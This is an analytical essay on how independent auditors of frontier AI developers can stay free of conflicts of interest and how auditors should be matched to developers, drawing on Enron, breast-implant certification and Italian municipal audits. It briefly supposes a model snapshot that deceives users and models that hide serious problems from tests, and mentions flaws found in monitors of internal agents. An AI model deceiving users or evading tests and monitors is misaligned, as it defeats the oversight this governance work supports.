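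Some evaluators avoid the problem by refusing fees. METR relies mainly on donations, says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and turns down donations from frontier developers' employees. In August 2026 it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months. Few organisations could raise that much, and Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes philanthropic support as unpredictable and insufficient. By contrast, Apollo Research says in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that it generally asks for a fair market fee but refuses any payment that depends on the outcome.

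### Consulting for the same client

The standard example of a consulting conflict is Arthur Andersen, once one of the world's five largest accounting firms. It audited the energy company Enron from the mid-1980s until Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, including consulting and tax advice. For part of the 1990s Andersen also ran much of Enron's internal auditing, so its outside auditors were relying on checks that their own colleagues had done.

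In February 2001 senior Andersen partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. They knew that Enron's accounting was aggressive and that it was doing deals with partnerships run by its own finance chief. They also discussed that Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. Carl Bass, an accounting expert at Andersen, had objected to some of Enron's accounting. Enron complained about him, and Andersen took him off Enron matters within weeks of the meeting.

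That November Enron restated several years of accounts, wiping out almost $600 million of profit, and in December it filed for bankruptcy. Andersen staff had shredded Enron documents, and in 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost nearly all its clients.

Some of Andersen's people had seen the warning signs, but the firm did not act on them, so in DeAngelo's terms its trouble went beyond P(find). Consulting adds to the pressure on an auditor because losing the client means losing both the audit and the consulting fees. The client can also punish an auditor for being difficult by cutting the consulting work, which attracts less attention than dismissing the auditor. If the auditor helped design what it is examining, an unfavourable finding is also a criticism of its own work.

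The consulting fees may not have been decisive in the Enron case, since $25 million a year for the audit was already a strong reason for Andersen to keep Enron happy. The case also shows a weakness in revenue caps. Enron's $52 million was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, well below a 10% cap on the whole firm, but the pressure fell on the Houston office and the partner in charge of the account. A cap for AI auditors should therefore also take into account how far the lead auditor's own pay and promotion depend on the client.

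The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 bars auditors of US-listed companies from selling those companies many other services, including internal auditing. The AI Evaluator Forum similarly says that embedded evaluators should have no "other significant commercial business" with frontier developers.

Auditors could end up assessing work they sold or helped design. If a developer bought Apollo's monitoring product, Watcher, and later hired Apollo to assess its monitoring, Apollo would be judging its own product. Apollo's published conflict rules cover grants and investments from the organisations it evaluates but don't mention product sales. METR prototyped the idea behind many developers' safety policies, in which safeguards grow with a model's measured abilities. That gives METR a reason to think well of the approach, even though it has no fee at stake.

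A ban on consulting for audit clients costs an accounting firm little, because it has thousands of other customers. It costs a specialist evaluator more, because the few frontier developers are also the most likely buyers of its tools and advice. The ban still seems worth the cost. An evaluator can advise one developer and audit another, provided it discloses this and the two companies' interests don't conflict.

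### Shares and job moves

An auditor who owns part of a developer loses money by reporting bad news. Someone with $1 million of shares would lose $50,000 if a damning report cut the price by 5%.

Banning auditors from holding any shares in AI developers would exclude a lot of expertise, since many people who understand frontier models own such shares. Former employees of private developers also find it hard to sell theirs at short notice. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that lead auditors hold no direct stake in the company they audit, and that everyone else on the team disclose theirs. Apollo is stricter and removes anyone with a financial interest in a developer from evaluations of that developer. This seems safer, because the specialist who runs the most important test can influence the result as much as the lead auditor can. Neither rule settles how to treat index funds, through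 which many auditors will own a little of Google or Nvidia.

Job moves create conflicts in both directions. An auditor who hopes to join a developer has a reason not to embarrass it. An auditor who used to work for the developer may be judging old friends, or systems they helped build. The usual safeguard is a cooling-off period, a fixed wait between working for one side and working for the other. For example, US law bars a firm from auditing a listed company if the company's chief executive or chief financial officer worked on its audit for that firm within the past year.

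In a field with a few hundred specialists, making a developer's former employees wait a long time before they can audit it could leave nobody to do the work. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a recent employee could work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical task, under a lead auditor who has no such tie. They acknowledge that the subcontractor could end up doing all the real work, with the lead in charge in name only, and suggest that lead auditors should have to sign their findings. A ban on moving from auditor to developer might lead ambitious researchers to avoid auditing altogether. A milder rule would require auditors to report any approach about a job immediately and to leave the audit if they want to pursue it.

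### Access to future models

An evaluator that takes no money from developers still depends on them for access to their next model. Developers decide who gets access and in what form, and researchers who probe models risk losing it, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes. A revenue cap can't limit this dependence, because access doesn't appear as a fee in an evaluator's accounts. METR, for instance, uses what it calls "significant free tokens" (free use of developers' models) for its evaluations, research and engineering.

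METR has been unusually open about how its relationships with companies affect its work. It said in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that the work relied on "strong working relationships with companies" and that this had influenced the design of the exercise. One result was a "silent exit option", which apparently let a company drop out without publicity. METR also disclosed that some details supporting its key claims were removed from the public version without an explicit note in the text.

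This admission should make readers somewhat more cautious about what the report left out. But METR has also published embarrassing findings about companies whose goodwill it needs. In 2026 it reported new vulnerabilities in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their internal agents.

Repeated work with the same company also makes an auditor less independent. METR lists seven reviews or tests of Anthropic's models, risk reports and monitoring between October 2025 and November 2026. Each probably made METR better at finding problems at Anthropic, but also more familiar with the people responsible for them. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators to reduce this familiarity, but a new evaluator has to learn the developer's systems from scratch, and one may not be available.

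A better safeguard would be a contract that guarantees the evaluator access for a fixed period, whatever it reports. The shortage of evaluators might also discourage retaliation, because a developer that has promised to hire an auditor can't easily punish one of the few qualified candidates for candour unless a less qualified one would satisfy the promise.

### What AEF-1 requires

The main attempt to write down independence rules for AI evaluators is AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. The AI Evaluator Forum published it on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. It has a standard and a checklist, which together run to about 19 pages. Evaluators, including people from METR, Transluce and SecureBio, wrote most of it.

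SecureBio, which helped to develop the standard, groups its demands under five headings:

- **Access and resources.** The evaluator should have enough of both for the job. SecureBio asks for versions of a model without safety filters, and says publicly when its access was too limited.
- **Conflicts of interest.** The developer must not control the evaluator, and payment must not depend on the results. The evaluator discloses any other potential conflicts.
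- **Autonomy.** The evaluator chooses its methods and controls the analysis and the write-up.
- **Transparency.** Readers should get enough detail about the methods, results and access to interpret the findings.
- **Sensitive information.** The evaluator may withhold dangerous or proprietary material. SecureBio's rule is that developers can't use redactions to hide unfavourable results.

The conflict-of-interest rules rely mostly on disclosure. This is the easiest safeguard to adopt in a small field because it excludes no evaluators. But it leaves the conflict in place, and readers have to guess how much to discount the report. It also works only if evaluators disclose the relevant interests.

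Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 allows too many conflicts of interest. Its checklist has a question about whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor, which misses people who left last month or have a job offer pending. Conflict policies elsewhere usually cover past interests too. The journal *PNAS*, for example, counts those from the previous 48 months. The checklist also has no specific question that would identify shares held by an evaluator's sister, an investor in the developer who also funds the evaluator, or an evaluator's hope of being invited to do the next evaluation.

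Some of the conflicts Bak-Coleman describes have occurred. One person who worked on METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the correct checklist answer for simultaneous employment was still "No". Another METR researcher contributed to a report that covered OpenAI after recently leaving the company, and the report's checklist didn't mention that past employment. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's new embedded assessors, took an investment from Anthropic in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it but does not bar Goodfire from the work. A tie to a competitor could make an assessor too harsh instead of too lenient.

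Bak-Coleman found the job talks in METR's own disclosures, so the information was public. AEF-1 also has a general duty to disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation, which a conscientious evaluator could read as covering most of these cases. But it lets the evaluator with the conflict decide what to disclose. Adding questions about the past four years, pending jobs, close relatives and donors' holdings would take very little effort. The job talks are a harder problem, because in most professions the person would have had to step aside.

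### Contracts that control timing, scope and publication

Even an auditor without conflicts can publish only what its contract allows. Most of these contracts are confidential, and sometimes the public never learns who the evaluator was. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), however, includes illustrative excerpts from its agreements on testing before release.

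The publication clause lets assessors use their work for research and academic publication only if the use is non-commercial and discloses no confidential information without OpenAI's advance written permission. They must also submit the text to OpenAI and get written approval before publishing. Confidential information includes the agreement's terms and anything assessors create or discover by using a non-public model, meaning one that OpenAI has not released to the general public by the planned publication date.

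These terms give OpenAI a lot of control over when assessors disclose their findings. An assessor who finds a serious danger before launch needs approval to warn anyone other than OpenAI. OpenAI described the same arrangement in its answers to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). Evaluators could publish freely about tests they ran independently on a released model, but they needed approval to publish results from the testing period before release. OpenAI also had the final say on what went into its system cards.

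The definition of a non-public model covers individual versions and snapshots. If an assessor finds that an early snapshot deceives users, and OpenAI retrains the model before launch, that snapshot never reaches the public. The assessor may therefore need permission to describe the finding long after the product has gone on sale. Under one excerpt, however, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets.

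OpenAI also has considerable influence over what assessors examine. By default it gives them access to models it intends to release, with deeper access where the evaluation requires it. For gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI asked outsiders to review its method for estimating the worst possible misuse rather than run their own version of the test. It had a fair reason, since few organisations outside the big developers have the equipment for such experiments. But this meant nobody outside OpenAI checked the result by repeating it.

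A developer's right to approve publication can deprive the public of much of the benefit of an auditor's independence. If an auditor has an audit quality of 0.54 and the developer blocks half of its unfavourable reports, the public gets an audit quality of only 0.27. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy. There is no evidence that it blocks half of the unfavourable ones, but outsiders could not tell if it did.

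Developers need some protection, because an assessor could accidentally reveal a trade secret or instructions for misuse. SecureBio protects both sides better by letting developers see its reports in advance and identify confidential business information for redaction, while keeping control of the conclusions. It also tells readers whether the redactions materially affect those conclusions. For its 2026 risk report, METR likewise gave participating companies a week's notice of a near-final draft, which it described as a notice, not a request for approval.

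The terms have improved since the first tests. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* says METR ran its early pilots with GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements, with no right to share its findings outside the companies. Apollo's 2026 agreement with OpenAI at least lets Apollo explain its conditions and limits publicly. Embedded work creates a newer risk, because evaluators may have to use developer-managed laptops while the developer logs their activity. Charnock and colleagues accept such security measures but warn that too much control over evaluators' notes and records could undermine the assessment. Standard terms would help with all of these problems. They would also make opinion shopping harder, because a company could no longer choose an auditor for accepting weaker terms.

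### Political and ideological ties

Government testers don't depend on developers' fees, but they have political superiors. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's AI centre, by then called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A White House could press testers to be lenient with a product it wants released quickly, or harsh with one whose maker it has quarrelled with. The report is not evidence that anyone changed a finding.

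Many private evaluators have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose donors have funded much of the research on catastrophic risks from AI. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported in September that critics had singled out some evaluators, including individuals at METR, for close ties to both the movement and the companies they would audit. Some White House officials and AI executives shared the concern about ties to companies.

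One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident, which involved an OpenAI agent, is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also just left to work at METR. Gyges also cites METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre it shares with some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic under the rules for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated.

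Bak-Coleman objects to the whole network, in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three kinds of organization. Bak-Coleman asks how the public would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and a charity with similar links had paid for the inspectors.

METR replied to Curi that it takes no money from frontier labs and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials said that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier labs are well placed to judge what models can do. These answers are reasonable but incomplete. A rule on pending appointments, for example, would also cover any talks about the board seat that began before the investigation ended.

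The two accusations also concern different biases. An evaluator with friends or a future employer at a company has a reason to be lenient. Believing that AI could cause a catastrophe is more likely to make an evaluator strict, or to make it focus on loss of control rather than fraud, discrimination or emotional dependence. METR states openly that humanity could lose control of AI systems, so readers can take this view into account. Belonging to the same movement as someone at a developer is weak evidence of bias towards that developer. Marriages, shareholdings and discussions about a job are much stronger evidence, and evaluators with such ties should step aside whether or not anyone involved is an effective altruist.

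Developers could also hire evaluators with different backgrounds, which would help reduce bias in what they look for. But most people outside this network have less experience with frontier models.

### Who gains from more auditing

People who argue for audits often stand to gain from them. The auditing paper by Brundage and colleagues has evaluators among its authors, as well as one person from UL Solutions, a product-testing firm, and two from the AI Underwriting Company. According to Bak-Coleman, one of those two is also a METR board member and was a founding adviser to Transluce. AVERI, which led the paper, has a less direct interest through its funders. One is an AI insurance company, which would benefit from better information about the risks it covers. Others work for frontier developers and may gain if an audit makes their company look trustworthy. AVERI has no dominant donor, which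 limits any one donor's influence but does not protect against interests the donors share.

Assurance firms have a more direct interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the White House accord for requiring independent assessments without defining who is qualified, what independence means or how to handle conflicts. Desai proposes minimum qualifications, conflict disclosures, independent quality reviews and, where appropriate, accreditation. Schellman already sells accredited AI assurance, so such rules would probably bring it business and make it harder for smaller rivals to compete. The criticism is still correct, because each company that signed the accord can currently decide for itself what counts as independent.

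## Ways of matching auditors to developers

Today a frontier developer usually both chooses its auditor and pays for the audit, but these roles can be separated. In Britain, when the Financial Conduct Authority wants an outside expert (a "skilled person") to review a bank, either the regulator or the bank can appoint the expert, and the bank pays in both cases. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) uses this arrangement as one of its models for AI.

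A developer that picks its own auditor has an advantage that payment rules can't remove. Without pressuring anyone, it can hire an auditor who sincerely believes a certain risk is overblown, or whose tests its models are likely to pass. That auditor will probably find fewer problems, even though it will report everything it finds and have no conflicts of interest to disclose.

### Free choice and opinion shopping

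Developers currently choose their own auditors. OpenAI picked the four organisations in its pilots, and Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture in September 2026 to build an evaluation practice. A developer knows its own systems better than anyone, so it can judge which specialists it needs. It can also start without waiting for an official to choose an auditor, and avoid auditors that might leak its secrets. A developer that wants to find its own faults may choose very well, but free choice doesn't protect the public from a developer that would rather not find them.

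Opinion shopping means choosing or replacing an auditor to get a favourable report. A company can talk to several auditors and hire the most lenient, dismiss one after a bad report, or commission several reports and publish the best. Suppose a developer has a serious problem, and any auditor it approaches would have an 80% chance of finding and reporting it. With one auditor, the developer has a 20% chance of a clean report. If it publishes only the best report, that chance rises to 49% with three auditors and 67% with five. This assumes that the auditors' mistakes are unrelated and that nobody hears about the discarded reports. A developer would struggle to arrange five full audits in secret, but a few preliminary conversations might tell it which auditors would be lenient.

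Companies and consumers in other industries choose lenient evaluators when they can. Kalkar and colleagues recount that before the 2008 crisis, a bank that failed to get a top rating for a package of mortgages could take it to another rating agency. Raji and colleagues cite studies that found car owners favoured lenient inspectors when they could choose, and were less likely to return to emissions stations that had failed them. Car owners didn't have to bribe anyone, because the stations could see which of them were losing customers.

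Disclosure makes it harder to shop for a lenient auditor. A company listed in the United States must announce a change of auditor within days and describe any recent disagreements with the departing auditor, which then states in a public letter whether it agrees with that account. AI developers could adopt the same rule at almost no cost, and could also list every audit they begin, including those they abandon. Neither step would reveal private talks with an auditor before a contract is signed.

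A company can also have a committee of independent directors choose the auditor instead of its managers. US law has required this of listed companies since the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. The committee can see internal complaints and past disputes that outsiders can't, and its members are not judging their own work. This protects against executives who want to hide a problem from the board. It offers less protection when the whole company would benefit from hiding the problem, because directors answer to the owners, and many victims of an AI accident would not be owners. Directors also depend on managers for most of what they know. Enron's audit committee kept Arthur Andersen as the company's auditor, even though an emeritus professor of accounting from Stanford chaired the committee.

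### Choice from an accredited list

With an accredited list, the developer chooses the auditor that suits it from those an authority has found competent, based on their qualifications and procedures. The list excludes plainly unqualified auditors, and the authority can remove an auditor for bad work. But the developer can still choose the most lenient auditor on the list.

The European Union has used lists of approved testing organisations for medical devices since the 1990s. National authorities designate these organisations, known as notified bodies. The maker of a riskier device picks one from any member state, pays it, and can't sell the device without its certificate. For example, the French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) picked TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing firm.

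For years PIP filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. TÜV Rheinland visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and PIP's staff hid the evidence. According to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. A patient in that case argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. French inspectors uncovered it in 2010, after reports of unusually frequent ruptures. By then about 300,000 women worldwide had PIP implants.

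TÜV Rheinland, which PIP deceived, was well known and properly accredited, so PIP doesn't appear to have looked for a weak auditor. The problem was that the rules required little of a firm on the list. The Court held that notified bodies had no general duty at the time to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records, although they had to act on evidence that a device might break the rules. A firm that did more than this would have been slower and more expensive for its clients than its competitors were. In 2012 reporters from the *BMJ* and *The Daily Telegraph* posed as the makers of an invented hip implant with a dangerous design, and found a Czech notified body willing to approve it.

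EU law now requires unannounced visits to medical device makers at least once every five years. A maker may not apply to two auditors (called notified bodies) at once for the same assessment, and it must tell a new one about earlier refusals and withdrawn applications. These are sensible rules for AI too, but the stricter standards led to a shortage of auditors. The EU had about 80 notified bodies for medical devices in the early 2010s, and authorities had approved only about 20 under the new law when it took effect in 2021. Queues grew, and the EU postponed its deadlines. California has since created a designation for AI verifiers, though its law doesn't oblige developers to use them.

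### Assignment by a regulator

Raji and colleagues compared 13 audit systems, ten of which they class as third-party. These ten fall into two groups:

| Who selects and pays | What the auditors examine | Type of auditor | Accreditation | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Radio equipment on sale; medical devices; children's products; organic food; listed companies' accounts; greenhouse gas reports in California | Private | All six | Accounts and greenhouse gas reports only |
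| The regulator | Airline whistleblower reports; clinical trials; drugs on sale; nursing homes | Public | None | None |

In the other fields compared here, companies that choose their own auditor can choose only auditors that some authority has accredited, whereas developers of frontier AI can choose anyone. Public inspection has a drawback too, since among the four kinds compared, only nursing home inspections are routine in every case. Complaints or signs of risk usually trigger the other three, which Raji and colleagues attribute to regulators' limited capacity.

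One proposal is for a regulator or accreditation body to choose the auditor, or for a central fund to pay. Its proponents argue that a third-party audit may be "functionally indistinguishable from first-party audit" when the company selects and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and faces few consequences afterwards. They cite two makers of software for screening job applicants. Pymetrics helped to frame the questions its auditors would ask. HireVue commissioned its own audit, controlled the scope, and handled all publicity about the results.

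The argument is persuasive, but the comparison can't prove it, because it describes how ten audit systems work without measuring which works best. None of the ten uses private auditors chosen by a regulator, the arrangement in many proposals for AI, so evidence for that arrangement has to come from elsewhere. The best-known experiment, in the Indian state of Gujarat, changed both how auditors were chosen and how they were paid, so it can't show how much selection alone matters.

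Having a regulator assign auditors prevents opinion shopping completely. The regulator can also compare an auditor's work for different developers and check for ties that a single client might overlook. Assignment works badly if the regulator doesn't understand what a developer needs, favours firms it already knows, or takes instructions from politicians. An official who chose a poor auditor also has a reason not to admit it.

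Kalkar and colleagues propose a procedure to limit these problems. An allocation committee with fixed terms, separate from the body that approves auditors, would invite qualified auditors to submit plans for each audit. It would first judge their expertise, security, staffing and past performance, then compare the prices of those who met the standard. If several qualified, they would take turns or compete. The developer could object to an assignment only by documenting a conflict of interest or a missing qualification.

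This is probably the best procedure anyone has proposed for a field with plenty of auditors. But the developer's right to object needs a limit. If four auditors qualify and the developer can disqualify three of them on minor grounds, it has in effect chosen the fourth.

### Random assignment

If auditors are assigned to developers by random draw, neither a company nor an official can steer the work to a friend. Auditors also have no reason to please a client in the hope of being chosen again, and the organiser needs to know only who is eligible. However, the draw may send an expert in biology to a company whose main problem is computer security.

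Italy has tried random assignment on a large scale. Mayors chose the auditors who checked their towns' budgets until a 2011 reform replaced their choice with a random draw. Each town switched only when its current auditor's term ended, which let researchers compare towns that had switched with towns that had not, according to Accounting Today's *Study finds selecting auditors randomly leads to financial improvement*. The towns continued to pay their auditors, so the reform largely isolated the effect of changing how auditors were chosen.

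*From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) found that the random draw broke the connections between auditors and mayors and led to lasting improvements in towns' surpluses and debt repayments. These improvements came from a sizeable increase in the towns' capacity to raise tax. They were greatest where auditors had been most at risk of capture by the mayor. They were also greater where the auditors had more expertise, which suggests that a random draw works best when everyone in it is good at the job.

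Vannutelli's study of Italian towns is the most relevant evidence for separating auditor selection from payment, but it doesn't carry over easily to AI. Town budgets resemble one another, and Italy has many qualified accountants. Frontier developers have fewer auditors to choose from, and those auditors' skills differ much more. Another limitation is that Vannutelli measured the towns' finances, not how many problems the auditors found or reported.

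### How much fit is worth giving up

In this example, three auditors can each take one client. The invented scores below show how competent each auditor would be at examining each developer.

| | Auditor 1 | Auditor 2 | Auditor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Developer B | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| Developer C | 6 | 5 | 4 |

The best of the six possible matchings assigns auditor 1 to A, auditor 3 to B and auditor 2 to C, for a total of 9 + 6 + 5 = 20. Free choice may not produce this matching, even if every developer wants the most competent auditor, because auditor 1 is the best for all three. If B signs auditor 1 first and the others then take the best auditor left, the total is 16. Someone who can see all the scores can therefore improve on free choice even when no developer is looking for a lenient auditor.

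If auditor 1 has a conflict of interest with A, four matchings remain, with totals of 17, 16, 16 and 13. In the best one, auditor 2 audits A, auditor 3 audits B and auditor 1 audits C. Choosing among the four at random gives an average total of 15.5.

Whether avoiding the conflict is worth three points depends on how much the conflict affects reporting. Suppose a score of 9 means that the auditor finds 90% of serious problems, and that auditors without a conflict report 90% of what they find. The best permitted matching is then worth 17 × 0.9 = 15.3. If auditor 1 stays with A and reports only a share r of its findings there, the original matching is worth 9r + (11 × 0.9), or 9r + 9.9, which is less than 15.3 only when r is below 0.6. Moving auditor 1 therefore improves the audits only if the conflict would make it hold back more than 40% of what it found at A. A distant friendship probably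 wouldn't do that, but a job offer to the lead auditor might. Another reason to move auditor 1 is that the audit of A would look more independent.

If free choice makes every auditor more lenient, outside assignment is easier to justify. Suppose that auditors chosen by their clients report 70% of what they find, and that free choice produces the best matching. Assignment with a total of 17 is then better than free choice if it raises reporting above 82%, and the random draw is better if it raises reporting above 90%.

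To do as well as careful assignment overall, the draw has to raise reporting by about 10%, for example from 80% to 88%. That could happen if the official who makes the assignments is open to influence. If the official is trustworthy, the draw only makes worse use of auditors' skills. A minimum standard reduces this loss. Ruling out any pairing with a score below 4 removes the worst matching and raises the average to 16.3, so the draw has to raise reporting by only about 4%. For frontier AI, a draw among auditors who have all shown they can do that particular job seems much better than a draw from a general register.

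### Insurers, customers and evaluators

An insurer that will have to pay for an accident has a reason to choose an auditor who finds problems, so letting the insurer choose protects against a developer that wants a flattering report. Insurers also have claims records from many companies, which show what tends to go wrong. Brundage and colleagues therefore call insurers "natural principals" for auditing, meaning its natural clients.

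An insurer choosing an auditor needs to know only about the losses it covers, and some insurers have begun to exclude harm from AI altogether. An insurer whose policy pays at most $100 million has no financial reason to care whether an accident causes $200 million or $200 billion in damage. Insurers might also accept a lenient auditor to win a developer's business. They seem better suited to choosing auditors for ordinary product failures than for catastrophic risks.

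A major customer, such as a hospital group or a defence ministry, can refuse to buy a system without an audit by a firm it trusts. It knows how it will use the system and would suffer if the system failed. This works only when the developer needs the sale, and some frontier developers, such as Safe Superintelligence, aren't focused on selling to businesses. The customer also has little reason to investigate models that the developer uses internally. If ten customers each want a different auditor, the developer may face ten shallow audits instead of one thorough one. Customers could avoid this by choosing an auditor jointly.

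Evaluators can also choose whom to examine. To some extent they already do, because they can't meet all the demand. Brundage and colleagues say evaluators consider how risky a system is and how much they would learn from the work. An evaluator free to choose can follow up a worrying report about a company that would never have invited an evaluation.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* counts choosing targets without the provider's approval as part of independence, but its evidence shows that this achieves little on its own. A developer can still refuse access to an evaluator that chooses it. The paper examined 12 evaluation projects in Africa. When evaluators designed the work but someone else controlled the computing power, data, funding or model access, the evaluators never had more than partial independence.

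One remedy is to guarantee access for auditors whom the developer did not select. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) describes giving a group of such auditors early access. This would work well alongside a regular audit but badly as the only method, because evaluators may all choose the most famous models. Brundage and colleagues, for example, found that outside assessment of Chinese frontier systems was sparse, and that Meta, Mistral and xAI had been less consistent than OpenAI and Anthropic in working with outside assessors.

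### Rotation and joint audits

An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, cited by Raji and colleagues, found that inspectors were more lenient with businesses they had inspected before. Mandatory rotation limits how long an auditor and client can work together. US law requires the lead partner on a listed company's audit to change every five years, while EU law generally requires a new firm after ten.

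The evidence on rotation is mixed. One study that Raji and colleagues cite found few benefits from changing the lead partner, but companies restated their accounts more often in the first two years after a change. That suggests the new partner noticed problems the old one had missed or tolerated. Other studies emphasize that rotation loses knowledge of the company. In food safety, frequent contact between inspectors and facilities may improve the inspectors' knowledge while making social pressure and even bribery more likely.

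Suppose an auditor finds 50% of a developer's serious problems in its first year, 65% in its second and 75% in each later year. Suppose also that it reports 95% of what it finds in the first year, and that this share falls by five percentage points a year as it gets friendlier with the staff. It then finds and reports 48% of serious problems in the first year, a peak of 64% in the third and 53% in the sixth. Under these assumptions, changing auditors every four years gives the best average, though any term from three to six years is nearly as good, and annual rotation is clearly worse. The real figures are unknown, and an AI developer may change so fast that an auditor never finishes learning about it, which would favour longer terms.

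Rotation also means that developers don't always get the auditor that fits them best. If each of the three auditors in the example above takes each developer in turn, the total averages 16.3, compared with 20 for the best matching. Companies can also evade the rule. Italian law forced the dairy company Parmalat to replace its auditor, Grant Thornton, in 1999, but Grant Thornton kept the audits of some subsidiaries, including the one at the centre of the fraud that led to Parmalat's collapse in 2003. An AI auditor could similarly stay on as a subcontractor after its term as lead ends, so a rotation rule should cover subcontractors too.

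For now, changing the lead auditor is cheaper than changing firms because the firm keeps its knowledge of the developer. A new lead also has less reason to defend old conclusions, but the firm still wants to keep the client.

In a joint audit, two firms examine the same company and both sign the report. A developer that wants a lenient report then has to find two lenient firms, and neither firm can quietly leave out a finding that the other knows about. France has long required joint audits for companies that publish group accounts, while Denmark dropped a similar rule in 2005.

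If two auditors each have an audit quality of 0.54 and their failures are unrelated, at least one of them reports a serious problem 79% of the time. But some failures will be shared. If no current test can detect 30% of serious problems, perhaps because the model hides them, the figure falls to 66%. Each firm may also leave the hard parts to the other, or they may divide the work so that nobody sees how the parts fit together. Joint audits seem most useful when the firms use different methods and both examine the most important evidence. If their terms were staggered, one firm would already know the developer well whenever the other was new.

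### Public or private auditors

Some audits may be too sensitive for a private firm that the developer chooses. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) draws on nine case studies to offer a three-step way to decide whether a public or private body should do an audit. Eight of the cases are American: aircraft safety, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, financial securities, and computer security at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth is the EU's system for auditing large online platforms.

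In **step 1**, the policymaker assesses criticality by asking how severe and uncertain the risks are, how much it costs to verify the company's claims, and how sensitive the evidence is. If the answers are worrying, a public body should do the audit or appoint a private expert to do it. The company may choose its own auditor only when the risks are well understood and the tests are standardised.

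**Step 2 is to consider efficiency.** The policymaker asks who has, or could build, the necessary staff, skills and access. A regulator can inspect a few aircraft designs closely, but it can't test every new radio device, so private auditors are better suited to high volumes of work that involve little sensitive information.

**Step 3 is to choose a suitable type of auditor** based on the first two answers. The choice can differ for each stage of an audit. For example, a private firm might run a test and a public body might judge the results.

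Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should be directly involved in testing for critical risks when the tests need gray-box or white-box access or reveal sensitive information. A private market under public supervision could handle most governance and security reviews, as well as standard black-box tests. They estimate that a country the size of the United States would need hundreds of public staff for this work, and that a single threat might require up to a dozen auditors.

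Having a public body appoint a private expert as auditor deserves more attention than it usually gets. None of Raji and colleagues' ten systems does this. The expert wants more work from the public body, so has a reason to do the job well, whereas an auditor chosen by the company has a reason to be lenient. Governments could also use METR's or Apollo's skills without hiring their staff.

The case studies give the logic only moderate support. Stein and colleagues looked at who performs audits in each industry, not at whether the audits work, and some of their measures are crude. For example, they estimated how uncertain a risk is partly from the length of the technical standards for it. They also use aviation as an example of heavy public involvement, but Boeing's 737 MAX shows that a public body can have formal responsibility and still leave the real examination to the company.

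### Too few auditors

All these methods work less well when there are few auditors. If only two firms can do the job, a developer can't shop around much, but a regulator also has little choice about which one to assign. Under rotation, the two firms would just swap clients, and joint audits would double the demand for auditors.

Conflicts of interest and security clearance requirements further reduce the number of eligible auditors. Suppose five firms can audit a certain developer, and each has a 40% chance of a disqualifying conflict. The chance that at most one firm remains eligible is about 9%. If only three of the five have staff with the necessary clearance, that chance rises to 35%. A regulator that assigns auditors by random draw might therefore have only one firm to choose from.

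Requiring security clearance also gives the government hidden influence over who audits whom. Stein and colleagues recommend clearance for gray-box and white-box audits of highly capable models, which is reasonable when the evidence could help someone build a weapon. But a government that grants clearances slowly, or refuses them to foreigners, can exclude an auditor without giving a public reason. It would be better to require clearance only for the team members who see the dangerous material.

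Brundage and colleagues expect mixed teams, with specialists working under a lead auditor. Such teams could also form a consortium. Kalkar and colleagues would allow both arrangements but would approve firms only for particular kinds of work, so an expert in classroom software could not automatically examine a company's cyber capabilities.

Consortia make better use of scarce specialists, but they are more likely than a single firm to have a conflict of interest. If four firms each have an independent 20% chance of a conflict with the developer, the chance that at least one has a conflict is 59%. Work can also go undone because each member assumes another has done it. Brundage and colleagues want the lead auditor to see the findings of any separate security assessment, so that each team doesn't assume the other has checked how the company protects its model weights. Consortia may also compete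 less than they appear to, because the same three biologists could be in every bid. An authority that assigns audits should therefore examine the whole team, not only the lead auditor.

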